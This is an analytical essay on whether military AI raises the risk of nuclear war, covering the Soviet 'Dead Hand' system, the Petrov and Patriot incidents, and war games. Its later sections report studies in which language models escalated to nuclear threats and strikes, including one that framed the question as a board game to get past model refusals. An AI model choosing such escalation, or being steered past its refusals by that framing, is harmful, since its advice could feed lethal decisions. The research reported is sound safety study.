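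Automated systems may also react to each other in ways that neither side intended. Altmann and Sauer imagine two swarms deployed close together during a crisis, each programmed to respond within a split second to signs of attack. One swarm's software might misclassify a glint of sunlight as a rocket flame. Neither side can test this encounter in advance, because neither has the other's software. Civilian algorithms have already caused problems by reacting to each other. In 2011 the pricing programs of two Amazon sellers raised the price of an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million.

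A similar spiral could begin with two moderate rules. Suppose Red's software keeps 10 per cent more drones near the border than Blue has there, and Blue's keeps 5 per cent more than Red has. Each full round of adjustment multiplies the numbers by 1.10 × 1.05 = 1.155, so after 16 rounds there are about ten times as many drones. Diplomats have about two weeks to intervene if a round takes a day, but only a quarter of an hour if it takes a minute. Stock exchanges can suspend trading when algorithms get out of control, as they did in the 2010 "flash crash", but no authority can suspend a confrontation between states.

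AI can also threaten the forces a state would use to retaliate. Horowitz describes drones that follow mobile missile launchers, and seabed sensors in narrow waters that detect passing submarines. A rival able to destroy each of twenty launchers with 95 per cent probability has a 36 per cent chance (0.95^20) of destroying them all. Buying forty more launchers would cut that to about 5 per cent, so their owner has reason to build more as well as to fire early. These figures assume that each strike succeeds or fails independently. A single flaw in the rival's tracking software could save all the launchers, but their owner can hardly rely on that.

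SIPRI points out that conventional and nuclear forces often share satellites, command posts and missiles, so a strike or cyberattack aimed at conventional forces can look like an attack on the nuclear deterrent. Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine includes drones among the aerospace attacks that might lead Russia to use nuclear weapons. Ukraine has since struck Russian strategic bomber bases with drones, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. This suggests that Russia's threshold is higher than a literal reading of the doctrine implies, but it is weak evidence of how Russia would react to a larger attack.

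Leaders who fear being killed or cut off may delegate authority in advance. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, US presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated nuclear launch authority in various circumstances. An officer with such authority can still hesitate when something looks wrong, but software acts whenever its programmed conditions are met. Conventional forces also face the choice of whether to delegate. Robert Work, then US deputy defense secretary, said in 2016 that the United States would let machines make lethal decisions only where events outpace human reactions, as in cyber warfare. But he conceded that a rival more willing to delegate might force the United States to reconsider.

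Rivals can easily misread the signals that uncrewed systems send. Outsiders cannot see how much autonomy a drone has, and Horowitz notes how hard it is to prove that a software accident was an accident. If a drone crosses a border, the other government has to guess whether it is lost, hacked or under orders. The endurance of uncrewed aircraft adds to the ambiguity. Horowitz and colleagues report that B-2 bomber crews have flown missions of up to 40 hours, while uncrewed aircraft have stayed up for 80. A state might keep nuclear-armed drones near a rival for days as a deterrent, and the rival might think an attack was about to begin. But the rival could shoot down a drone without killing anyone, which might make it easier for both governments to avoid further escalation.

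Finally, competition encourages states to field systems too early. Altmann and Sauer expected autonomous weapons to spread more easily than nuclear ones, because they need no uranium or centrifuges and thieves can copy the software. They wrote in 2017 that such weapons were not yet operational, and Russia's V2U suggests that they were right about where the technology was heading. Horowitz thinks the danger is greatest when militaries are enthusiastic enough to deploy a system before its serious safety problems are solved. Militaries would not deploy the system if progress were very slow, and very fast progress might solve those problems before deployment. A force that shortens its tests to keep up with a rival also makes accidents and misread signals more likely.

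### Reasons to expect less danger

Horowitz gives the opposing case almost as much space, and parts of it are strong. Better software could detect a launch sooner and give leaders more time. Suppose a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, staff need 10 to assess the warning, and a launch order takes 8 to carry out. The leader then has 12 minutes to decide. If AI halves the assessment time, the leader has 17. But a rival could erase this gain by deploying a missile that arrives in 20 minutes, which would leave the leader only 7. Commanders might also use the extra minutes to prepare a launch instead of checking the alarm.

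Good warning can also calm a crisis. If each side can see that the other is not preparing an attack, and knows that its own preparations would be visible, a surprise attack becomes less likely and less tempting. Horowitz and colleagues add the example of Russia and the United States, which reportedly stopped aiming their missiles at each other in peacetime after the Cold War. Automation probably made this easier to accept, because either side could restore its targets in about 10 seconds. However, Russian missiles reportedly return to their wartime targets if launched without a flight plan, so an accidental launch could still start a war.

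Another argument is that militaries want weapons that work and that they can control. Horowitz doubts that armed forces would let machine-learning software run early warning alone if they knew its flaws, and several nuclear powers have pledged to keep humans in control of nuclear use. When the US Air Force was planning its B-21 bomber, the general in charge of its nuclear forces said he liked having a "man in the loop".

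Russia is the exception. It has reportedly developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered, nuclear-armed torpedo that would travel without a crew. At its reported speed of 70 knots, Poseidon would need more than a day and a half to reach New York, so it could arrive after Russia and the United States had agreed to stop fighting. Horowitz also thinks autocrats may like automation because they distrust their officers. A dictator who fears a coup, or soldiers refusing to launch, may feel that software gives him more control. The military desire for control is therefore a weaker safeguard in some countries than in the United States or Britain.

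The argument about submarines and mobile missiles is the strongest, at least for large nuclear powers. After finding a launcher, the attacker must send its position to a weapon and hit the launcher before it moves away. If a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, a launcher driving at 60 kilometres an hour can be anywhere within 30 kilometres of where it was found, an area of about 2,800 square kilometres if it can drive in any direction. If the missile takes 10 minutes, the area is about 310 square kilometres. The attacker also has to destroy nearly all the launchers at once, while their owner is trying to hide them. At sea, the drones that would follow submarines have small batteries and poor communications, and covering even narrow passages would take a very large number of sensors.

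SIPRI expects the most important retaliatory forces of technologically advanced nuclear states to survive in the near term, but thinks smaller forces, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea, may become more vulnerable. An assessor should therefore not treat the survivability of American submarines as evidence that Pakistan's launchers are safe.

Horowitz accepts that the danger would grow if AI and related technologies advanced faster than most experts assume. He cites a 2017 survey in which AI researchers expected, on average, that machines would be able to do mathematical research in about 45 years, but it took less than ten. Better algorithms can get more out of the sensors a navy already has, even though they cannot change how sound travels through seawater, so estimates of how well submarines can hide need regular revision.

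### Automatic retaliation

One unsettling argument that military AI could make war less likely is that a machine might deter attack better than a person. A leader whose country has already suffered a nuclear attack may see no point in retaliating, and an enemy may count on that, whereas a machine programmed to retaliate would do so anyway.

The Soviet Union is the only country reported to have built something close to this. Horowitz and colleagues describe the system, called Perimeter or "Dead Hand", from interviews with former Soviet officers, though other former officials say it never entered service. Leaders would switch it on in a crisis, and a network of light, radiation, seismic and pressure sensors would monitor Soviet soil for nuclear explosions. If it detected one, the system would check whether it could still communicate with the General Staff. If no order to halt came within a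 set period, between 15 minutes and an hour, it would pass launch authority to duty officers in a bunker. They could then launch rockets that would fly over the country and transmit launch codes to the missile silos, so people would still make the final decision.

The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, although a deterrent normally works only if the adversary knows about it. According to the same officers, its purpose was to reassure the Soviet leaders themselves. A leader who knew that retaliation would follow even after his death could wait when a warning was ambiguous. On this account, automation improved crisis stability by reducing the pressure to "use or lose" the missiles. But the secrecy meant that American leaders could not take into account what a single nuclear explosion on Soviet territory might set off.

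In the invented game, certain retaliation would make striking alone as bad for Red as a mutual strike. With the original payoffs, Red's threshold would rise from 57 to 70 per cent. But the game leaves out war by malfunction, and an automatic system adds some chance of that every day it is switched on. The owner must also convince the enemy that the system exists and is running. Horowitz and colleagues compare an owner who cannot do this to a driver in a game of chicken who tears out the steering wheel but cannot throw it out of the window.

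Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation makes a nuclear threat more convincing. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft there. Participants first read an ambiguous warning and then an explicit nuclear threat, which either left the decision to President Putin or gave it to a computer. In a survey of 800 members of the British public, the automated threat raised the estimated chance of nuclear use by about 12 percentage points and the perceived risk of an accidental launch by 13 points, compared with the human-controlled threat.

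Among 117 British members of Parliament, the estimated chance of nuclear use was essentially the same with automation (39.1 per cent) as without it (38.5 per cent). Yet the MPs were about 9 percentage points less likely to support defying the threat when it was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates, or thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters if a machine was involved.

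These results give only limited support to automatic retaliation. The threat in the experiment protected an invasion, so the findings suggest that an aggressor, who could buy the same system as a frightened defender, could use it for blackmail. Participants also read that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was on, which removed the owner's hardest problem, convincing an adversary of that fact.

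### Which states take the risks

In his 2026 theory, Horowitz tries to predict which governments would buy such a machine. His central claim is that a state's confidence in its second-strike forces largely determines how dangerously it adopts AI. A government that is sure it could retaliate after any attack gains little from extra speed and has no reason to accept unreliable software. A government that fears losing its missiles in the first half hour may accept the risk of an accident to get a faster or automatic response.

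Some evidence fits this theory. American officials have shown little enthusiasm for using AI in the core of nuclear command, and Horowitz expects North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, to find automation more tempting. Horowitz and colleagues also report that Chinese officials worry more about missing a real attack than about false alarms, while the reverse is true of American officials. The theory would predict the Chinese view in a country less sure that its missiles would survive.

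Russia is a harder case because it has a large and varied arsenal, yet has shown the most interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons. Horowitz explains this by Russia's perceived conventional weakness, which makes it rely more on nuclear weapons. That is plausible, but it is a different cause from doubt about surviving a first strike. The theory also concerns what leaders believe, which outsiders can rarely observe. If analysts infer a lack of confidence from a state's decision to automate, the theory cannot be proved wrong. A fair test would need separate evidence, such as leaders' statements or how they disperse their missiles. Horowitz acknowledges that there is too little evidence so far to settle the matter.

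If he is right, a state that gets better at hunting its rival's missiles can make the rival's nuclear command more dangerous. It might push the rival towards automatic launch even if it keeps humans in charge of all its own weapons.

Horowitz combines this claim with a cycle of trust. When a technology is new, people expect too much of it and stop looking for its errors. After some disappointments they trust it too little, even though it has improved. With experience, their expectations eventually match its performance, which he calls calibration. He considers the early, overconfident period the most dangerous, because a military may then rely on flawed warning software or take risks because it trusts its surveillance too much. Too little trust also does harm, since officers may ignore a tool that could have exposed a false alarm. During the American Civil War, Union generals distrusted breech-loading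 and repeating rifles that were already mature, and their army probably fought less well as a result. A little distrust may still be useful in missile warning, where it protects against automation bias.

The cycle is more plausible for rifles than for nuclear warning systems because soldiers find out quickly whether a rifle works, while warning crews can learn only from false alarms and days without alarms. Years without an alarm may lead crews to trust a system that has never faced a real attack. Some militaries may therefore never calibrate their trust in these systems.

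### What an alarm is worth

An invented warning system shows how misleading a good record can be. On any day without an attack, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of raising a false alarm. It detects 99 per cent of real attacks, and the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million. The probability that an alarm is real is

(0.99 × 0.000001) / (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.001 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.001,

or about 0.1 per cent. Roughly 999 alarms in 1,000 are false, even though the system is right on 99.9 per cent of days.

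False alarms occur about every 1,000 days, or 2.7 years. If a human check catches 95 per cent of them, one gets through about every 20,000 days, or 55 years. If two rivals each have such a system, one of them will have an uncaught false alarm about every 27 years. If the staff doing the check come to trust the machine and catch only half of the false alarms, the interval for one country falls to five and a half years.

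A second sensor can help more than a second person if it fails for different reasons from the first sensor. If the two sensors' false alarms were independent, both would have one on the same day about once in 2,700 years. But if one in fifty of the first sensor's false alarms has a cause that also triggers one in the second, such as a shared software fault, this would happen about once in 130 years. Buyers should therefore ask what the sensors have in common before asking how accurate each one is.

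The same alarm is much more likely to be real in a crisis. If leaders think the daily chance of attack has risen to 1 in 1,000, an alarm is real about 50 per cent of the time. In the first-strike game, a government that saw this alarm would wait under the original payoffs, where the threshold for striking is 57 per cent, but strike under the faster ones, where it is 33 per cent. If the alarm also passed the human check, the probability that it was real would rise to about 95 per cent, assuming that the check never dismisses a real attack. Much of this depends on the leaders' estimate of the danger. There is no good data for that estimate, and fear tends to raise it.

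Horowitz and colleagues also suggest that the alarm on the screen should describe what the sensor measured, such as a flash, instead of announcing a missile launch. An officer then has to interpret the flash, which takes time but leaves room for doubt. That delay is less dangerous for a country whose submarines would survive an attack than for one whose only missiles are about to be hit.

### Questions to ask of any system

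People outside the programme office should answer these questions, because the office wants its system approved. A second team should answer them as the rival would, using only what the rival can see. A bad answer should lead to a change in the design, the deployment or the number bought, or to a written reason for accepting the risk. One bad answer does not have to stop a programme, since a system that alarms a rival may also prevent a defeat.

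| Question | Answer that should cause concern |
|---|---|
| Could it help to find or destroy the rival's retaliatory forces? | Yes, or the rival has good reason to think so |
| Does it make striking first cheaper, or waiting more dangerous? | It works best in a surprise attack, or an enemy could easily destroy it on the ground |
| How many minutes will leaders on each side have to decide? | Fewer than now, or nobody has estimated the rival's |
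| What happens when it meets the rival's automated systems? | Each reacts to the other with no cap and no pause for a person |
| What may it do if it loses contact? | It can attack or continue an attack, and nobody can recall it |
| Can the rival tell an accident from an order, or a conventional weapon from a nuclear one? | Only by trusting its owner's word |
| How often will it raise a false alarm that people fail to catch? | The estimate assumes alert staff and sensors with no shared faults |
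| What if it fails or an enemy hacks it during a crisis? | Commanders can no longer do the job without it |
| How will the rival probably respond? | By building more missiles, putting them on alert or automating their launch |
| Which tests did the schedule cut short? | Those involving jamming, deception or other automated systems |

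## What incidents, war games and simulations show

Most of the dangers behind those questions are still predictions. No two nuclear powers have fought a major war with large numbers of machine-learning systems, so assessments rely on accidents with older machines, war games, and incomplete reports from recent wars. Some of the best-known numbers also need checking. In February 2026, many news outlets ran headlines saying that AI models had turned to nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of simulated crises, but they did not all mean the same thing by this.

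### Three incidents

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system reported the launch of one American missile and then four more (World Economic Forum, 2018). Its sensors had picked up sunlight reflecting off high clouds. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, had only a few minutes to judge the warning, because his superiors needed most of a missile's half-hour flight time to respond. He reported a false alarm because he doubted that the United States would start a war with only five missiles and because ground radar showed nothing. He later said he had been only about half sure that the alarm was false.

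Petrov used knowledge that was not built into the system. A learned system could make the same kind of mistake if its training data left out sunlight at that angle. But if Petrov had passed the alarm on, his superiors might also have waited for radar confirmation, so the incident doesn't prove that he prevented a war.

People had less time during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both men on board. The battery's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The Tornado did not answer the electronic query that identifies friendly aircraft, probably because of a fault. According to the British inquiry, the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and had trained to react quickly and trust the system. On 2 April another battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18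 for a ballistic missile and killed its pilot. The army credited Patriot crews with engaging nine Iraqi missiles, so about two in eleven of their targets were friendly aircraft.

Patriot relied on hand-written rules. The inquiry found that the system's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were too broad because they covered types from around the world, not just those Iraq might have had. Engineers can narrow such a rule directly, which they cannot do with a learned classifier. The Tornado case is also good evidence that human approval can fail as a safeguard. A person made the final decision, but had only a minute and little information beyond what the machine supplied.

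The stock-market crash of 6 May 2010 is only an analogy for military AI, but it is the best-documented case of automated systems reacting to one another. That afternoon an investment company's program began selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. It was set to keep its sales at 9 per cent of the trading volume in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-frequency traders bought the contracts and resold them to each other, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster. At one point these traders exchanged 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds while their combined holdings hardly changed. The Dow Jones index fell nearly 9 per cent within minutes and recovered within an hour, according to *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, a journalist's account of the risks of military AI.

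The futures market began to recover after the exchange's software halted trading for five seconds. No human supervisor could have diagnosed the problem and stepped in that quickly. Economists still dispute how much of the crash the selling program caused, and a British trader later admitted placing fake orders in the same market.

Like the Amazon pricing spiral, the crash did not require machine learning. It is weak evidence of how severe a similar military incident would be. Many trading firms responded to the confusion by withdrawing from the market, whereas a ship's crew that sees something strange on its radar may open fire. The exchanges also cancelled the most extreme trades afterwards, but a missile strike cannot be undone.

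### War games with people

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, reports on a war game in which both people and autonomous systems made decisions. The players put their systems on different autonomy settings to signal resolve, and the speed of the systems led to inadvertent escalation. A player who signals resolve by letting machines fire without human approval also gives up the time in which a person could have stopped a mistake.

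Wong and colleagues also suggest that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, and that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those of de-escalation. But their evidence on speed comes from one game, which can show that a path to escalation is plausible but not how likely it is. The organisers also have to decide how machines that don't yet exist will behave, so the result partly reflects their assumptions.

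In *AI GONE AWRY Game, 2023-2024*, a Hoover Institution study at Stanford University, Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas asked people from government, the military, industry and academia how they would use a new AI tool in a crisis between China and the United States over Taiwan. The study ran from August 2023 to November 2024. In the autumn of 2025, the journalist played a Hoover game on the same theme, in a group that advised the Chinese president on whether to switch on a system that would coordinate the defences of a whole naval force. The system had been 95 per cent accurate in tests but had never been used in combat. At that accuracy, and if its errors were independent, it would have a 40 per cent chance of misclassifying at least one of ten approaching craft.

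Every group kept the system in a mode that required human approval before firing, even as the crisis got worse. A few days later in the scenario, the system malfunctioned, fired on an American ship and killed US soldiers. The organisers appear to have scripted the malfunction. If so, the game can't be used to estimate how often such systems fail, but it shows how people respond when one does. The players' caution is encouraging, but they were in a conference room, and officers whose own ships were about to be hit might choose differently.

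In early 2023, researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran crisis games with human players as a randomised trial, varying the rival's use of AI. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports that different levels of AI had no observable effect on strategy. Players still combined diplomacy, economic pressure and influence campaigns. This is evidence against the idea that leaders will panic merely because a rival has more AI. The result differs from RAND's but doesn't contradict it, because the CSIS games tested players' uncertainty about a rival, while the escalation in RAND's game came from the speed of machines already in use.

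### Early tests of language models

Researchers began using language models as players in war games soon after chatbots became popular. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had models run invented nations. The models included early versions of ChatGPT and Claude, as well as Meta's Llama-2 Chat, according to Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and without a reliable pattern. Some started arms races, and a few games ended in nuclear use. The most violent model was a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training, which suggests that such training can reduce escalation.

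That study had no human players for comparison, but *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with 214 national-security experts in a simulated US–China crisis without nuclear options. The models broadly agreed with the experts but could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario strongly affected their responses. They were also poor at imitating different kinds of people. All these models are now several generations old, so the results are mainly useful as history, but few later studies have compared models with people.

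### What the 95 per cent counts

The most widely reported study is *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

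On every turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They picked from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to full nuclear war. Payne gave each action a score that the models could not see, such as 450 for a tactical nuclear strike on a military target. If a model chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that an "accident" would turn it into a more extreme one.

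The paper uses the 95 per cent figure for two findings. In 20 of the 21 games, both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, which begins with announcing that nuclear weapons are "under consideration". Payne also writes that there was tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of games, meaning that at least one side reached a score of 450 or more. The headline of King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), refers to the first finding, while the text gives both.

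The second figure probably overstates actual use, because it counts every score of 450 or more, including 850 and 950, which stand for threats to destroy cities and not necessarily for strikes. Payne notes three cases in which a side made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If those threats came in three different games, and nobody used a nuclear weapon later in any of them, actual use still occurred in 17 of 21 games, or 81 per cent.

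Full nuclear war happened three times in the simulations. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times GPT-5.2 chose a lesser action that the accident rule escalated to full nuclear war. Nuclear threats and strikes rarely made opponents back down. After nuclear-level actions of any kind, including signalling, opponents de-escalated 25 per cent of the time. After actions scoring 450 or more, they did so 18 per cent of the time by one of the paper's counts and 14 per cent by another.

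### How the rules and prompts favoured escalation

The game's scoring makes these results less surprising. On each turn, the side that chose the more forceful action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a lead of five points won the game. A model that made a concession while its opponent did not would lose territory. A human player who wanted to win might also have avoided the eight conceding options, though Payne finds it "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming" that the models never chose one in about 650 choices.

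Another rule rewarded crossing the nuclear threshold. Threats against cities earned their full score only after one side had used a tactical nuclear weapon. Before that, they counted as a much milder threat. Nuclear attacks wore down both sides' forces, but civilian deaths did not affect who won.

Some prompts also encouraged nuclear use, so models that chose it after reading them were partly following their briefing. In one scenario, Payne told the models that whichever side struck first would probably survive and that success required "decisive nuclear action". In another, he told them that the nuclear taboo existed for good reason but that all options had to be considered when the alternative was national annihilation.

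Payne points out that the rules do not explain everything, because models behaved very differently under the same rules. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a dispute over an alliance, the game ran for 40 turns and neither side went beyond the mildest nuclear signal. When Claude played Gemini in the same scenario, the game escalated to threats against cities.

GPT-5.2 played very differently when games had a deadline. It lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models but won six of eight with a deadline, and its median peak score rose from 175 to 900. The games with deadlines also had different stories, often with higher stakes, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the story. Still, testing GPT-5.2 only in open-ended games would have given a badly misleading impression of it.

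### Later tests with other models

No public study appears to have repeated Payne's game with newer models, but two studies from August 2026 addressed related questions. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 scenarios written by experts, collecting about 380,000 answers with variations and repeats. In the crisis scenarios, a model advised a real country and picked one of five actions, from no escalation to nuclear use. Every model chose nuclear use in fewer than 2 per cent of crisis answers, though they chose nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent.

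This looks like a sharp contradiction of Payne's results, but part of the gap comes from counting answers instead of games. One of Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, with two choices per turn, or about 31 choices. If each had an independent 2 per cent chance of being nuclear use, the chance of at least one in a game would be

1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 47%.

A model that rarely chooses nuclear use in any single answer could therefore choose it at least once in nearly half of long games. The rest of the gap probably comes from the scoring, the prompts and how each side reacts to the other.

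Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models a much starker choice. They advised a nuclear-armed nation on its final move against an opponent that could not retaliate. Touchent told the models that the nation's leadership expected to win, but did not mention civilians. Touchent presented the task as a board game because several models had refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike.

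When the nation was already winning easily, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Adding an instruction to reason in English, which most officers would consider harmless, raised the English figure to 93 per cent.

GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies, so its results show how much depends on the set-up:

| Study | Task for GPT-5.2 | Result |
|---|---|---|
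| Payne, open-ended games | Lead a state for up to 40 turns | Scored 450 or more in 1 of 6 appearances |
| Payne, games with deadlines | Lead a state for at most 12 to 20 turns | Scored 450 or more in 8 of 8 appearances |
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five actions | Nuclear use in fewer than 2% of crisis answers |
| Touchent, in English | Make the last move against a defenceless opponent | Launched in all 90 runs |

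None of these numbers is GPT-5.2's "real" rate of nuclear use, and models often gave different answers even to an identical prompt. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, with the options in random order, and all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of crisis prompts. For 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others. Models also chose nuclear options more often when advising North Korea (31 per cent of answers) than when advising the United States (10 per cent). Some of this gap may reflect real differences in doctrine, and the study had no human answers for comparison.

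Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that games played only by models provide data about models, not about human conflict. They also offer a plausible explanation for why models escalate, based on their training data. The classic texts on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it. Officials express their doubts in private meetings, and what they say there does not end up in training data. This would explain the models' frequent threats better than it explains why the same models almost never chose to use nuclear weapons when Jensen and colleagues asked them.

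### Whether these studies distract from likelier dangers

Peter W. Singer, a political scientist who writes about war and technology, thinks this line of research gets too much attention. In AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), he argues that no government is likely to let a machine decide on nuclear use. American law calls for a human in the loop, and Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to the same principle in 2024. He adds that leaders are too sure of their own judgement to hand over the most important decision of their lives. Singer cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions.

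Singer worries more about AI making people more likely to choose war. Governments that believe the AI race has a single winner may feel less secure the more they spend. Deepfakes and overconfidence may lead them to misjudge each other. New weapons also leave less time to think. His main example is the hypersonic glide vehicle, which manoeuvres around sensors and could cut the time for a decision from 15–30 minutes to less than ten.

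In *Shall we play a game?* (February 2026), Payne wrote that "No one's handing nuclear codes to ChatGPT", but that models are starting to advise human strategists and militaries will soon use them in combat decisions lower down the escalation ladder. Jensen and colleagues oppose using language models for nuclear decisions but similarly think the models may shape the assessments and options that reach leaders.

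Singer is more convincing about delegating decisions to AI than about taking its advice. He is probably right that leaders would not blindly follow a machine against their own judgement, but a president choosing among three options may not know that a model drafted them, or that it would have drafted different ones if run again. *How AI could make wars go nuclear* reports that the top American general in South Korea has said he regularly consults ChatGPT on command decisions. Singer's list of dangers rests mostly on historical parallels, such as the naval race before 1914, which are no easier to test than Payne's simulations. His case is stronger when he asks funders to spend more on arms racing and misperception, since these dangers can arise without any government breaking a promise.

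### The wars of 2025 and 2026

Recent wars provide some evidence of misidentified targets, but hardly any evidence of machines escalating a conflict on their own. During the war in Gaza, the Israeli military used a system called Lavender to identify suspected members of Hamas. Some reports put its error rate at about 10 per cent. AI Frontiers reports that US forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks of the 2026 war with Iran, about one every four minutes. At that pace, misidentifying even 1 per cent of targets would mean about 100 wrong targets in four weeks.

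One American strike in that campaign killed at least 175 people at a school in Minab, most of them children. US officials said that their forces widely used Claude and the Maven targeting system during the campaign, but it is unclear whether either played any part in this strike. The strike is evidence of a targeting error, but it can't be attributed to AI unless investigators find that one of these systems contributed to it.

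The brief 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan is more relevant to nuclear stability. It was probably the first between nuclear-armed rivals in which both sides used AI-augmented weapons and AI-generated misinformation. The journalist writes that misinformation spread widely on social media and pushed both sides towards more aggressive stances. This supports Singer's concern about misperception, although nobody can say how the two governments would have acted without the misinformation. The conflict ended without nuclear use, and no public account shows that an autonomous weapon widened it.

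The absence of such cases is only mildly reassuring, because militaries have mostly used AI against much weaker opponents or, in Ukraine's case, to hold off a much larger one. Governments also keep their logs secret, so outsiders might not learn that a machine had caused an incident.

### How much each kind of evidence can bear

Investigated incidents deserve the most weight in judging whether AI makes war between major powers more likely, because the stakes were real and investigators could question those involved and examine the equipment. But there are very few such incidents, and they mostly involve software that predates modern machine learning.

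Randomised games with people come second. They can isolate the effect of one change, but researchers would have to run many of them to detect anything except a large effect. Single games such as RAND's come third. Planners can use them to find routes to escalation they had overlooked, but should not take probabilities from them. Reports from current wars come fourth for now, because outsiders rarely know what the software contributed. A full public inquiry into one strike could move the evidence from that strike to first place.

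Language-model simulations are the least useful evidence on this question, but they are the most useful for a headquarters deciding whether a model should summarise intelligence or draft options in a crisis, since they test the model directly. Even for that decision, the published results are a poor guide, because the models of late 2026 are newer than those in the studies. The headquarters should test its own version of the model with its own prompts, repeat each question many times, and vary the deadline and the language.

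We would also learn more from Payne's game if military officers played it under the same rules. If they used nuclear weapons about as often as the models did, the scoring would be the likely cause. Much less frequent use by the officers would considerably strengthen the case against using such models for advice in a crisis.

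## Writing responsibility and limits on speed into doctrine

A headquarters that uses a model to draft options, or a base that lets a gun select its own targets, still has to decide who is responsible for the result. A system could be predictable, well documented and unthreatening to rivals, yet still kill the wrong people with nobody answerable for it. Responsibility requires named people who have the authority to refuse or stop the system, knowledge of how it fails, and time to use both. An official who signs forty approvals in a month of 160 working hours has at most four hours for each. If each file runs to 500 pages, that is too little time for a careful review, and the signature mostly shows that the official received the file.

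The Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, which grew out of a 2023 summit in The Hague, made a similar point in its report *Responsible by Design* (2025). As the title suggests, the commission wants states to build responsibility into a system from the start. This makes sense because design choices, such as where to put the stop control and how many seconds an alert gives the operator to respond, determine much of what an operator can answer for. Engineers make these choices before any operator sees the machine.

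### A counter-drone gun from purchase to use

Suppose a US air base buys a gun to shoot down small drones. A radar detects flying objects, and a machine-learning model sorts them into drones, birds and crewed aircraft. In automatic mode, the gun fires at drones unless an operator stops it. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, sets the main rules for such a weapon.

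| Stage | Who decides | Evidence needed | Sign of a merely formal approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | Programme manager | Contract terms on test access, updates and shutdown | The contract repeats official principles but sets no pass marks |
| Legal review | Military lawyers | Full test results for the intended targets and surroundings | The lawyers signed before the last tests, or set no limits |
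| Senior approval | Three senior officials, unless the gun is exempt | Tests, legal review, training plan | The programme claims an exemption without recording why |
| Rules of engagement | Commanders | Local air traffic and likely threats | The rules do not explain how to recognise a crewed aircraft |
| Training | The armed service | Exercises with jamming and planted errors | Everyone passes, and nobody has practised stopping the gun |
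| Incident report | Commander, then outside investigators | Protected logs and a rerun of the software | The report blames the operator before anyone reruns the software |

A 2026 SIPRI report examined the procurement of military AI. According to a summary from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, this is the stage when states specify how people and machines will interact, carry out legal reviews and check that a system works. Many states are now changing their procurement rules to buy AI faster, and SIPRI wants them to include their legal duties and political commitments in the new rules. For the gun, a useful clause would set a requirement that testers can measure, unlike "governable AI". It might read: "The gun must cease fire within one second of an operator's command, in every mode."

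Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, after which the campaign group is named, requires member states to review whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol, but its own directives require such reviews. In a memorandum of 28 September 2026, Hegseth gave lawyers 10 days to review counter-drone weapons, starting when they receive the information they need, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. That is enough time to read a test report, but hardly enough to run missing tests. The 149 flawless trials that support a 98 per cent requirement take eight days at 20 a day, not counting analysis. A lawyer who finds that nobody tested the gun near light aircraft should therefore reply that the information is incomplete and the 10 days have not started.

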